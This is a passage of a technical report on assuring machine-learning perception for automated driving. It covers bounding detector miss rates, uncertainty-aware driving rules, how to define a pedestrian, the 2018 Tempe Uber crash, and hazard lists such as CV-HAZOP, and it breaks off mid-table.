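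A detector processes one frame at a time, but the dangerous patterns are sequences. The last step therefore uses a formula, called the linking expression, to convert an error rate per frame into the probability of a dangerous sequence. Testers count only the frame errors that belong to the pattern. When the team retrains the detector, it has to remeasure these frame error rates and recalculate the bounds, but the structure of the argument stays the same.

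### The stopped car

The worked example in *The missing link* uses PointPillars, a 2019 detector for lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses), and KITTI, a 2012 dataset of summer daytime driving around Karlsruhe. Both are outdated, so the results are weak evidence of how a current detector would perform. The method still applies, and the worked example has the same 40 km/h speed limit as the running example.

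In the scenario, the vehicle approaches a stopped car and begins to brake gently about 35 m away, to stop 4 m short of it. If the detector loses the stopped car, the planner stops braking and may even accelerate. The researchers used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption begins 19.65 m from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 s, or five frames at ten frames per second. The detector's output goes to a tracker, a program that follows each object over time and drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the whole approach.

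If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the probability of a dangerous approach is at most

Σ (k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This includes some harmless cases, such as two separate groups of nine misses, which the tracker would bridge.

To estimate p, the researchers took KITTI frames with a car ahead and counted how often PointPillars missed it. They separated crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 m, because they expected more misses there. Since a sample can make a detector look better than it is, they added a margin for sampling error:

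upper bound = m + z · √(m(1 − m) / N)

Here m is the measured miss rate, N is the number of test frames, and z is 2.58 for 99 percent confidence. The margin is valid only if the test frames are representative.

| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
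| Bound on 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. For the exposure, the researchers assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m. The vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames mark the end of such an approach. With the crash rate set to 1, the bound for this pattern is

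1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state

where a state is one moment of driving.

The paper has two apparent misprints that would affect an implementation of its method. Definition 9, which introduces the frame metric, counts the frames without the hazardous error, so it would give 0.948 for the nominal scenes instead of the 0.052 in the results table. The first version of the binomial formula starts at one miss instead of 14, which would put the probability of a dangerous approach at about 98 percent for a miss rate of 0.067.

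### Few crowded frames, large bound

Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of the misperception bound, even though they make up only about 4 percent of the data. PointPillars did slightly better in crowds, missing the car in 4.5 percent of the frames against 5.2 percent elsewhere, so the high bound is not a reason to retrain it on more crowded scenes. The bound is high because there were only 67 crowded frames, with three misses, and the margin for so small a sample is larger than the miss rate. The binomial formula then magnifies the difference in p. Raising p from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

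If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate of 0.045, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to 0.059. The misperception bound would fall to 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, about a ninth of the published value (own arithmetic). Both bounds would fall only because more frames were tested, since the detector would be the same. Of the seven sources, the table therefore shows a gap in development coverage (F2), which is easy to mistake for a weakness of the model (F6).

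The margin is too small for the crowded scenes. Its formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, which the researchers consider acceptable above 30 frames, but the approximation is poor with only three misses. At the same confidence, the exact binomial limit is about 0.154, compared with 0.110 in the paper. Using the exact limit would raise the overall misperception bound about sixteenfold (own arithmetic). A team with so few errors in its test set should use the exact limit, which any statistics package can calculate.

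### The bound as a distance

A probability per state is easier to judge when converted to a distance between crashes. The published bound allows about one crash in 10,000 approaches. With an approach every 500 m, this report calculates one crash per 5,000 km, or one per 44,000 km with the larger crowded test set.

Burton and co-authors (2026) cite 3.85 million km between collisions and 11.6 million km of collision-free testing. The second figure is about three times the first, as expected from the 3/n rule for 95 percent confidence. For comparison, Waymo's robotaxis had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 1.26 million km, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS. Auto Service World reports 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in comparable areas, or one per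 400,000 km.

PointPillars might have caused crashes less often than once every 5,000 km, because the bound is conservative. It assumes a stopped car at every intersection, an approach that always begins at the speed limit, and a crash whenever 14 misses occur. But the bound covers only one hazard, and even for that hazard the evidence falls short of Burton's first figure by a factor of almost 800.

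Engineers can also use the template in reverse to derive a requirement from a target. Suppose a team accepts one collision per 3.85 million km and allows a tenth of these collisions to be with stopped cars. The detector may then cause one such crash per 38.5 million km, or one in 77 million approaches. Solving the binomial formula for p gives a tolerable miss rate of about 3.8 percent per frame, including the margin for sampling error (own arithmetic).

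A reviewer should be suspicious of this result because the formula treats successive frames as independent. PointPillars already had a measured rate of about 5 percent, so under this assumption a modest improvement would seem to take the vehicle from one crash in several thousand kilometres to one in tens of millions.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

A stopped car looks almost the same from one tenth of a second to the next, so if its shape or paint causes the detector to miss it once, the detector will probably miss it again. *The missing link* acknowledges this and limits the independence assumption to typical cars. It says that an unusual car missed in one frame will probably be missed in all the frames that follow, and it proposes a separate linking expression for such cars, which the case study does not include.

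The omission matters. If the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, in every frame, one approach in 1,000 is dangerous for that reason alone. This is ten times the published misperception bound and corresponds to a crash every 500 km (own arithmetic). To stay within the budget of one crash in 77 million approaches, the detector could miss at most one stopped car in 77 million in this way.

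A per-frame miss rate is not enough to determine whether a vehicle can tolerate its detector's misses. If the detector missed every car in about one frame out of 19, its miss rate would be 5.2 percent, and the tracker would nearly always compensate. The rate would be the same if the detector never detected one car in 19 and always detected the others, but one approach in 19 could then end in a crash.

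The remedy is to test whole encounters and record how misses cluster within each. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 30,000 independent approaches without a dangerous sequence to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 contains one. At one approach per 500 m, that is a feasible 15,000 km of driving. Showing that the system meets the budget of one in 77 million would take about 115 million km. Most teams can't drive that far, so they would also need other evidence, for example from a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

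This problem affects the pedestrian detector in the running example even more. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 35 m ahead of the car, which is travelling at 40 km/h and can brake as hard as the one in the case study. The car needs about 22 m to stop, so it can travel another 13 m before braking, which takes just under 12 frames. The tracker cannot fill in these frames because it has no earlier detections of this pedestrian. The hazardous pattern is therefore a miss in each of the first 12 frames. In practice, a detector misses a person 12 times in a row when it cannot recognize them for a lasting reason, such as a dark coat in front of a dark van. If the team instead assumed independent misses at a rate of 6.7 percent, it would expect this pattern less than once in 10¹³ encounters and could wrongly declare the hazard solved. The measurement field of the gap entry should therefore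 give the longest run of missed frames in each encounter alongside the miss rate.

### Driving rules that allow for uncertainty

With ISCaP, engineers take the planner as given and work out which errors it can tolerate. They can also change the planner so that it tolerates more. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that guarantee no collisions as long as everyone follows them. The first rule sets a safe following distance, which is the distance the car travels during its reaction time, plus its braking distance, minus the distance the vehicle in front travels while it brakes. The rule works only if the car knows these distances and speeds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, therefore treats errors in measured positions and recognized objects as a separate problem.

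Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, extended the rules to uncertain perception. The name stands for Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety. The method begins with the set of actions that the rules permit in a given state of the world. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, a misperception is a potential safety risk if the perceived state permits an action that the true state forbids:

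Safe(perceived state) ⊄ Safe(true state)

If the car mistakes a stopped vehicle for open road, continuing is permitted in the perceived state but not in the true state. Mistaking a van for a lorry at the same distance and speed would usually not change the permitted actions, so the error is irrelevant to safety. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, it has fewer permitted actions than it should. It may stop needlessly, but the criterion does not count this as a risk.

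The true state is unknown on the road, so the vehicle cannot apply this test while driving. The solution that Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, describes is to let perception report a set of credible states, which he calls an imprecise world model. An exact speed becomes an interval, and an uncertain class becomes a broader one, such as "obstruction" in place of "vehicle". The planner may then take only those actions that are safe in every state of the set:

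Safe(S) = ∩ Safe(s) for all s in S

A vehicle ahead that is moving at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If perception measures its speed only to within 0.5 m/s, the planner has to allow for a speed of 9.5 m/s and a stopping distance of about 9 m. With a further uncertainty of 25 cm in the vehicle's position, the following car must stay about 1.2 m further back than it would with perfect perception (own arithmetic).

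PURSS derives requirements for the perception component from the different levels of certainty that different decisions need. In Czarnecki's example, perception first determines whether anything obstructs the lane, and then whether the obstruction is a vehicle the car can follow or a static object.

| Perception must establish | Accuracy | Level | Share of time within the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something obstructs the lane | Distance ±5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100 percent |
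| Whether the obstruction is a vehicle or static | Distance ±25 cm, speed ±0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90 percent |

The level is presumably the acceptable probability that the true state lies outside the reported set. The second requirement can be looser because a car that cannot tell a slow vehicle from a static object can safely treat the obstruction as static and stop. It has no such fallback if it overlooks the obstruction.

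The method makes the demands on perception explicit, but a learned detector may be unable to meet them. Before the PURSS paper appeared, Czarnecki wrote that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires, and he saw a use for machine learning in anticipating risks further ahead. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ level in the first row of the table, or the one in his earlier sample requirement. He also noted that RSS makes a car drive more cautiously than people do, for example when merging. Wide uncertainty intervals add to this caution, and if they were so wide that they ruled nothing out, the car would be safe but would never move.

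Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) try to limit this drawback in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*. They choose the safety distance so that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a set risk threshold. The vehicle then does not have to be safe in every credible state, but someone has to justify the threshold and the underlying probabilities.

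A later method by Salay and colleagues, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* also covers, grades misperceptions by the harm they could cause. Its measure, incurred severity, is the worst harm that could follow from actions based on the perceived state, minus the worst harm that could follow with correct perception. Correctly classifying a pedestrian therefore scores zero. The case study covered only uncertainty about an object's class, not about its existence, position or speed. For the pedestrian detector, the omitted uncertainties matter more than class uncertainty, because its most dangerous error is to miss a pedestrian entirely.

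Engineers can also work out how much error an existing controller tolerates. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) describes a workflow in which engineers design a controller for perfect perception, add a specified amount of uncertainty to its formal model, and then modify the controller to restore its safety guarantees. In a case study, the researchers looked for the largest uncertainty the system could tolerate. That limit can serve directly as a requirement for the perception team, if the team can show that its errors stay within it.

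### Requirements work since 2025

Engineers still have no routine way to derive requirements for a learned component from a vehicle-level safety goal. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) describe systematically specifying traceable requirements as one of the most significant challenges in assuring such components. Their case study, like the ISCaP one four years earlier, concerns an automotive perception component.

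Herd and colleagues focus on estimating performance once a team has decided which failures matter. Their method, CUBICS, divides the ODD into situations by combining conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, so three conditions with two values each give eight situations. For each situation, the team keeps a separate record of successes and failures, which can come from a detector running in shadow mode, where its outputs don't affect the vehicle. The overall result weights each situation by how often it occurs, much as ISCaP weights its perception-only conditions.

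Unlike ISCaP, CUBICS reports the lack of evidence as a separate number. With r failures in n trials, it assigns a belief of r/(n + 2) to failure and an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows. For the PointPillars test frames, the uncertainty would be 0.029 in crowded scenes and 0.0014 in nominal ones (own arithmetic). An engineer would see from these values that the crowded scenes need more data, whereas ISCaP's single bound combines the shortage of data with the detector's performance.

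Herd and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv12, a camera-based object detector that they had trained on the BDD100K driving dataset. They report detailed results for detecting people, which makes the study closer to the running example than PointPillars is. However, they assume that trials within one situation are interchangeable and share a roughly constant failure probability. A car or person that the detector misses in every frame violates this assumption, much as it does in ISCaP, unless the team counts each encounter as one trial. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, so many of them will have even fewer than 67 frames.

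## Defining what the system must recognize

A miss rate is clear only if the definition of what the detector should find is clear. When people interpret that definition differently (F1), they label the data differently, so two teams can test the same detector on the same recordings and report different miss rates.

### Hard cases for a short definition

Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. They offer this definition as an example, not a finished specification. It works for most people on most streets, but some cases are harder.

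| Case | Under the 2018 definition | Effect on data selection (F2) | Effect on labels (F5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian | Engineers may file the scene under cyclists | Some labelers choose "cyclist", and some leave the bicycle out of the box |
| Standing on an electric scooter | Rider, if a scooter is something one rides | Scooters get into the pedestrian data only by accident | The upright posture leads some labelers to choose "pedestrian" |
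| Sitting in a wheelchair | Unclear, because a wheelchair may count as a vehicle | A search for people on foot misses these scenes | "Pedestrian", "other" or no box at all |
| Printed on a poster | Not a person | Nobody collects posters unless the definition mentions them | Some labelers draw a box around the figure |
| Half out of a parked car | Unclear, because the person stops being an occupant at some unstated moment | Engineers may file the scene under parked cars | The box first appears in a different frame for each labeler |
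| Waiting on the kerb | Not a pedestrian, unless "road" includes the pavement | Recordings of people beside the road look irrelevant | The box appears only when a foot touches the roadway |

An unclear class definition can make a detector less safe, as the case of wheelchair users shows. Few of them appear in the dataset, and labelers mark some of those as "other". When the detector correctly reports one of these people as a pedestrian, the test counts a false alarm. If an engineer then retrains the detector to reduce false alarms, its test score improves, but it learns to miss people in wheelchairs.

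The kerb matters because a detector that also reports people on the pavement would often give the tracker earlier detections, which it lacked for the pedestrian who stepped out 35 m ahead of the car.

Engineers call this kind of problem a semantic gap. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd take the term from earlier work, where it means the gap between the intended and the specified function. It arises when people's intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the written specification. Burton and Herd trace it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of context. For example, most people know without a rule that a driver must not hit someone in a wheelchair.

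A longer definition covers more cases but is still incomplete. In the abstract of her talk *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* (2019), the software engineering researcher Marsha Chechik gives "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that is hard to define. She argues that completely specifying most complex functions of this kind is either impossible or too expensive.

### The Tempe crash

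On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used recorded data to reconstruct how the automated driving system classified her. The system had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and a class called "other" for unknown objects. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when it first detected her.

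| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
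| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The system used an object's class to predict its movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as static. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their measured velocity if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Each time the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways.

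The NTSB report gives two explanations for why the system did not assign the pedestrian class. Its factual part attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalking, which would make location part of the definition of a pedestrian. According to its analysis, the system could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing midblock. This second explanation fits the report's own description of the design better. It implies that the class was available and the system failed to assign it, for reasons that could include the training data, the labels, the sensors or the network. The report does not give the definitions of the classes, so it is unclear whether Uber's labelers would have counted someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian.

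There was a semantic gap about how pedestrians behave. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators had reported pedestrians crossing midblock, and operator training covered such encounters. People at Uber knew about jaywalking, but nobody had included it as a possible goal in the system's path prediction.

The tracking decision to discard the earlier positions may have mattered more than the wrong class. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact. Even within the system's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), the car could have stopped in about 42 m (own arithmetic, ignoring processing delay). The system could therefore have avoided the crash even after classifying her as a bicycle, if it had predicted that the bicycle was crossing.

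The crash also had causes in planning and supervision that no definition of a pedestrian would have fixed. Once the system recognized the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

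After the crash, Uber added midblock crossing as a possible goal, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the braking delay. In the company's own simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. The simulation used a later version of the whole system, so it cannot show which change would have been enough.

### Writing and testing a definition

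Czarnecki and Salay name two ways to assess conceptual uncertainty, expert review and statistics on disagreement between labelers, but do not give a full procedure. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write the definition with its inclusions and exclusions. Czarnecki and Salay would also have the specification list features that affect recognition within the ODD, such as clothing, lighting, the degree of occlusion and how crowded the street is. For every exclusion, name the component that will handle the excluded object. If the pedestrian detector excludes scooter riders and the cyclist detector covers only bicycles, the planner never learns about someone on a scooter.

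2. Have experts review it. The reviewers should include someone who knows the planner and someone who knows how people use the streets in question. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, uses a Fagan inspection to validate its machine-learning requirements. This is a formal review in which inspectors study a document individually before they meet to record its defects. The same method would suit a concept definition.

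3. Run a pilot labeling round. Several labelers independently mark a few hundred images chosen for their hard cases, and write a comment whenever they hesitate. The team then computes how often they agree, with the statistics covered under labeling errors. To separate a vague definition from a poor image, ask the labelers about the same case in words, for example "a man is pushing a bicycle across the road". If they still disagree, better images will not help.

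4. Decide the disputed cases. A majority vote among labelers is a poor method, because they cannot know what the planner will do with each class. The person responsible for vehicle safety should ask how the road user might move and what would happen if the planner expected something else. Someone pushing a bicycle can turn and cross the road at walking pace, so for planning purposes they belong with pedestrians.

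5. Give the result a version number and store that number with every label. When the definition changes, the team can find the labels it affects, correct them, and repeat the tests that used them.

Labelers can also agree on the wrong answer. If they all call a person pushing a bicycle a cyclist, the disagreement statistic is zero, so the team has to check the pilot labels against the written definition as well.

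For the running example, a second version might read: "A pedestrian is a person on the roadway or within 3 m of its edge who is not inside a motor vehicle and is not riding a bicycle, motorcycle or scooter. This includes people who are pushing a bicycle, using a wheelchair, lying on the ground or getting out of a car with at least one foot on the road. It excludes pictures, statues and mannequins." At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person needs about two seconds to cover the 3 m. In that time a car at 40 km/h travels about 24 m, slightly more than the 22 m it needs to stop. A running child would need a wider strip, so the reviewers should question the 3 m figure.

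The whole exercise takes experts and labelers perhaps a few weeks of work. More of the work comes later, because each new version can require relabeling and retesting.

### Partial specifications

When nobody can define a concept completely, engineers can still write down conditions that hold for part of it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives an example of a sufficient condition, meaning one that is enough to make something a pedestrian:

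Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The condition is that the image I shows an object with two legs, a torso, two arms and a head, all connected. A person whose legs are behind a van does not meet this condition but may still be a pedestrian, so the specification is only partial.

The paper points out a grounding problem, since the formula explains "pedestrian" through "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which nobody can fully specify as patterns of pixels either. The condition also fits a cyclist or a person on a poster, so it identifies a human figure and not a pedestrian in the 2018 sense. As printed, the formula does not require the head to be connected to the other parts. Small omissions like these are easy to make, and reviewers who do not read logic can miss them in formal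 notation.

Partial specifications seem most useful as checks. A necessary condition, one that every pedestrian meets, can expose errors even when the whole concept isn't defined. For instance, if the box and distance of a "pedestrian" imply a height of 4 m, the label or the detection is almost certainly wrong. Such a rule takes little effort to write and little compute to run, but it catches only the errors that someone thought of. A condition about body parts takes much more of both, since it needs a reliable detector for each part. Salay and Czarnecki returned to the approach a year later in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019).

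### Coarser classes

Another remedy is to use a broader class for doubtful cases, like the earlier "obstruction" in place of "vehicle". If the system can't tell whether someone is walking or riding, it labels them "person, type unsure", and the planner must allow for everything a pedestrian or rider could do, including a sudden turn across the road.

Uber's coarse "other" class did not meet that last condition. The system treated objects in the class as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so uncertainty about the woman's class made the car less cautious. A coarse class improves safety only if the planner treats every object in it at least as carefully as it would treat the most vulnerable kind of object the class includes.

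The drawback is unnecessary braking, which Uber had introduced its braking delay to avoid. Some evidence suggests that the increase in unnecessary braking can be modest at low speed. After removing the delay, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph (40 km/h, as in the running example). However, Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop, and the change concerned emergency braking in general, not coarse classes.

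To decide which classes to merge, a team must know the consequences of confusing them. Burton and Herd mention Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, a method by Salay and colleagues for assessing the risk of a classification at different degrees of uncertainty. In the running example, mistaking a standing adult for a statue is usually harmless if the planner stops for both, but it could be fatal if the planner predicts that the statue will stay still.

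### Requirements based on what people can recognize

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human performance as the reference instead of defining the object. If a change in an image, such as frost or blur, does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either. They turn this into two requirements that a program can check. Correctness-preservation requires the system to be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to keep giving the answers it gave for the originals, right or wrong.

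Both requirements need a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. The researchers use

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when a changed image looks as good as the original. They set Δᵥ to 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the image.

To find how much change people tolerate, researchers tested about 2,000 participants online with eight kinds of change: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, compression and two kinds of colour change. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". No participant saw more than one version of the same picture. For pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers collected 40,000 answers on changed images and another 40,000 on originals. They then found the amount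 of change, Δᵥ, at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to a Δᵥ of 0.84, and consistency with the answers on the originals held up to 0.91.

The thresholds were stable when the researchers recalculated them from subsets of the images, but they did not carry over to another dataset. On CIFAR-10, which contains much smaller images, the threshold for accuracy under frost was 0.61.

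None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. For the ImageNet models, however, the drop in accuracy was never much more than half a percentage point. The test adds a margin for sampling variation, which makes it so strict that a model fails even if it does equally well on changed and original images. For ResNet50, a widely used network, the margin for noisy images was about 1 percentage point. Its accuracy on the originals was 99.53 percent, which left only 0.47 points for improvement, so with that margin it would have failed even if it had classified every noisy image correctly (own arithmetic). A team that adopts the method should use larger test batches, which reduce the margin, or state a small drop in accuracy that it will accept.

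Of seven classifiers compared on compressed CIFAR-10 images, one ranked second on both an existing benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation. It was fairly accurate overall, but compression changed its answers for many individual images, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

Prediction-preservation needs no labels for the test images, so it is useful while a definition is still in dispute. A team that has not decided how to classify scooter riders can still require the detector to classify them the same way in frost as in clear weather. But the method cannot settle the definition. Hu and colleagues took the correct answers from ImageNet's class hierarchy, and clearer images would not resolve a disagreement about whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian.

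The researchers estimate that human testing requires only 1,000 seconds of viewing for each kind of change (5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each), compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. The estimate leaves out the time participants take to answer and the work of screening them and preparing images. A team also needs a new experiment for each task and each type of image. The detector in the running example would need one with pedestrians in road scenes from its own camera, and 0.2 seconds may be too short for that task. Participants could overlook a distant or half-hidden person whom a driver would notice over several seconds, and the resulting requirement would allow the detector to miss that person too.

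### A gap entry for the definition

For the running example, the second version of the definition and a coarse class for doubtful cases offer the most benefit for their cost. The entry below, which uses invented figures, records the issues they leave unresolved.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F1, with effects on F2 and F5: people with or on small vehicles, people getting out of cars, and people at the edge of the road |
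| Claim affected | The detector reports every pedestrian early enough for the car to stop from 40 km/h |
| Mitigation | Version 2 of the definition after expert review, correction of 1,900 labels, and a class "person, type unsure" that the planner treats as able to cross at any moment |
| Measurement | Five labelers disagreed on 18 percent of the hard-case images under version 1 and on 4 percent under version 2. Testers report the miss rate for each hard case separately |
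| Remainder | Labelers still choose different frames for the moment when someone leaves a car. There may be kinds of road user that nobody has considered |
| Restriction on use | Lower speed when passing a stopped car with an open door |
| What would reopen it | A new kind of small vehicle on the streets, a change in how the planner uses the classes, or a person on the road whom neither the pedestrian detector nor the cyclist detector reported |

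## Testing the effect of scene and sensor conditions

A person can fit the written definition of a pedestrian exactly and still be very hard to see. Czarnecki and Salay attribute scene uncertainty (F3) to distance, occlusion, poor light and clutter. The sensor properties they list (F4) include sensing mode, range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement. Engineers have to vary scene and sensor conditions together, because the same street scene can be easy to interpret with one camera and impossible to interpret with another.

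### How much of a pedestrian the camera records

For a lens without distortion, the height of an object in the image is

h = f · H / Z, with f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

where H is the object's real height, Z its distance, W the width of the image in pixels and θ the horizontal angle of view. Suppose the camera in the running example has an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree lens, so that f is about 1,663. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall then covers the following number of pixels from top to bottom.

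| Distance | Whole person | Lower half hidden | Only the top 45 cm visible | Whole person, 120-degree lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 141 | 71 | 37 | 47 |
| 40 m | 71 | 35 | 19 | 24 |
| 80 m | 35 | 18 | 9 | 12 |

A person at 40 m whose legs are behind a van covers as many pixels as a fully visible person at 80 m. With the wide lens, a fully visible person at 40 m covers only 24 pixels. A test result of "reliable up to 40 m" therefore applies only to one camera and one degree of occlusion. If the camera is given a wider lens, the team has to repeat the test.

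At dusk a camera needs a longer exposure, and anything that moves across the image during the exposure blurs. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the centre of the image shifts by about 580 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/1000 s keeps the blur below one pixel, but at 1/50 s it is about 12 pixels, more than half the width of a person 40 m away. Tests that cover dusk only on straight roads, or turns only at noon, would not reveal this effect.

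### Listing the conditions with CV-HAZOP

The procedure is to list the conditions that could degrade perception, keep those that can occur in the ODD, test each at several levels of severity, and find the level at which performance falls below the requirement. The first step is the easiest to do badly, because people tend to list only rain, fog and darkness.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to make the list more complete. In a HAZOP, experts divide a system into parts, name the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm it could do.

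Zendel and colleagues treat vision as a flow of information from a light source to an algorithm, and count anything that causes information to be lost as a hazard. Their model has seven parts: light sources, the medium (such as air), objects, interactions between objects, the observer's lens, the observer's electronics, and the algorithm. Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. The experts worked on these for a year, with at least three researchers covering each part, and produced 947 entries. A later dissertation, *test data for dependable computer vision applications*, gives the number as over 1,000.

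An annotated copy that someone has put online, *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist*, includes this entry on light sources:

| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Position | Part of | Only part of the light source is visible | It looks different at the image's edge than in the middle | Overexposure of parts of the image |

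To use an entry, a team checks whether its meaning and consequence can occur in the ODD, then whether the hazard matters for the task, and rewrites the entry if it is too general. In the running example, the light source is the low winter sun, which the brief for the detector did not mention. The rewritten entry could be "the sun at the upper edge of the image washes out a pedestrian in front of it", and the test would place a dummy in front of the sun at several sun heights. Other entries are harder to think of unaided, such as a reflecting surface so close to the camera that the system mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. This might happen with a pedestrian reflected in a shop window.

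Filtering the list takes much less work than making it. For stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras, six experts sorted the 947 entries into 289 that were relevant, 552 that did not apply and 106 that they could not judge from existing data. They then searched three public datasets for the relevant hazards. KITTI, which also supplied the test frames for the stopped car, contained the most, with 76 of the 289 (26 percent). All three datasets largely lacked effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together.

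The hazards on the list do seem to be real. Zendel and colleagues compared the error rates of six stereo algorithms in the marked image areas with their error rates over whole images. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher in the marked areas, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) used a tailored checklist and nine algorithms, and again found that frames with hazards tended to be difficult. These were all stereo algorithms, so the results are only indirect evidence for a pedestrian detector. The model also describes a camera, so a team using lidar or radar would have to add parts and parameters for that sensor.

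The KITTI results were erratic because the reference distances came from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb laser scanners too. The scanner gave a reference distance for 46 percent of the pixels overall but only 37 percent of those in the hazardous areas. The most difficult pixels were therefore the most likely to be missing from the test, a problem that matters well beyond stereo vision.

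### Ranking the errors with Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

CV-HAZOP traces how a condition causes a loss of information, but it does not show how dangerous the resulting error would be to road users. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways a component can fail and traces the consequences of each. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted FMEA to perception as Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which the failures are wrong or uncertain classifications. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, cites their work as an FMEA of a classification model with an automated-driving case study.

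The row below is invented for the running example and follows the general FMEA layout.

| True object | Output | Planner's response | Worst effect | Measure |
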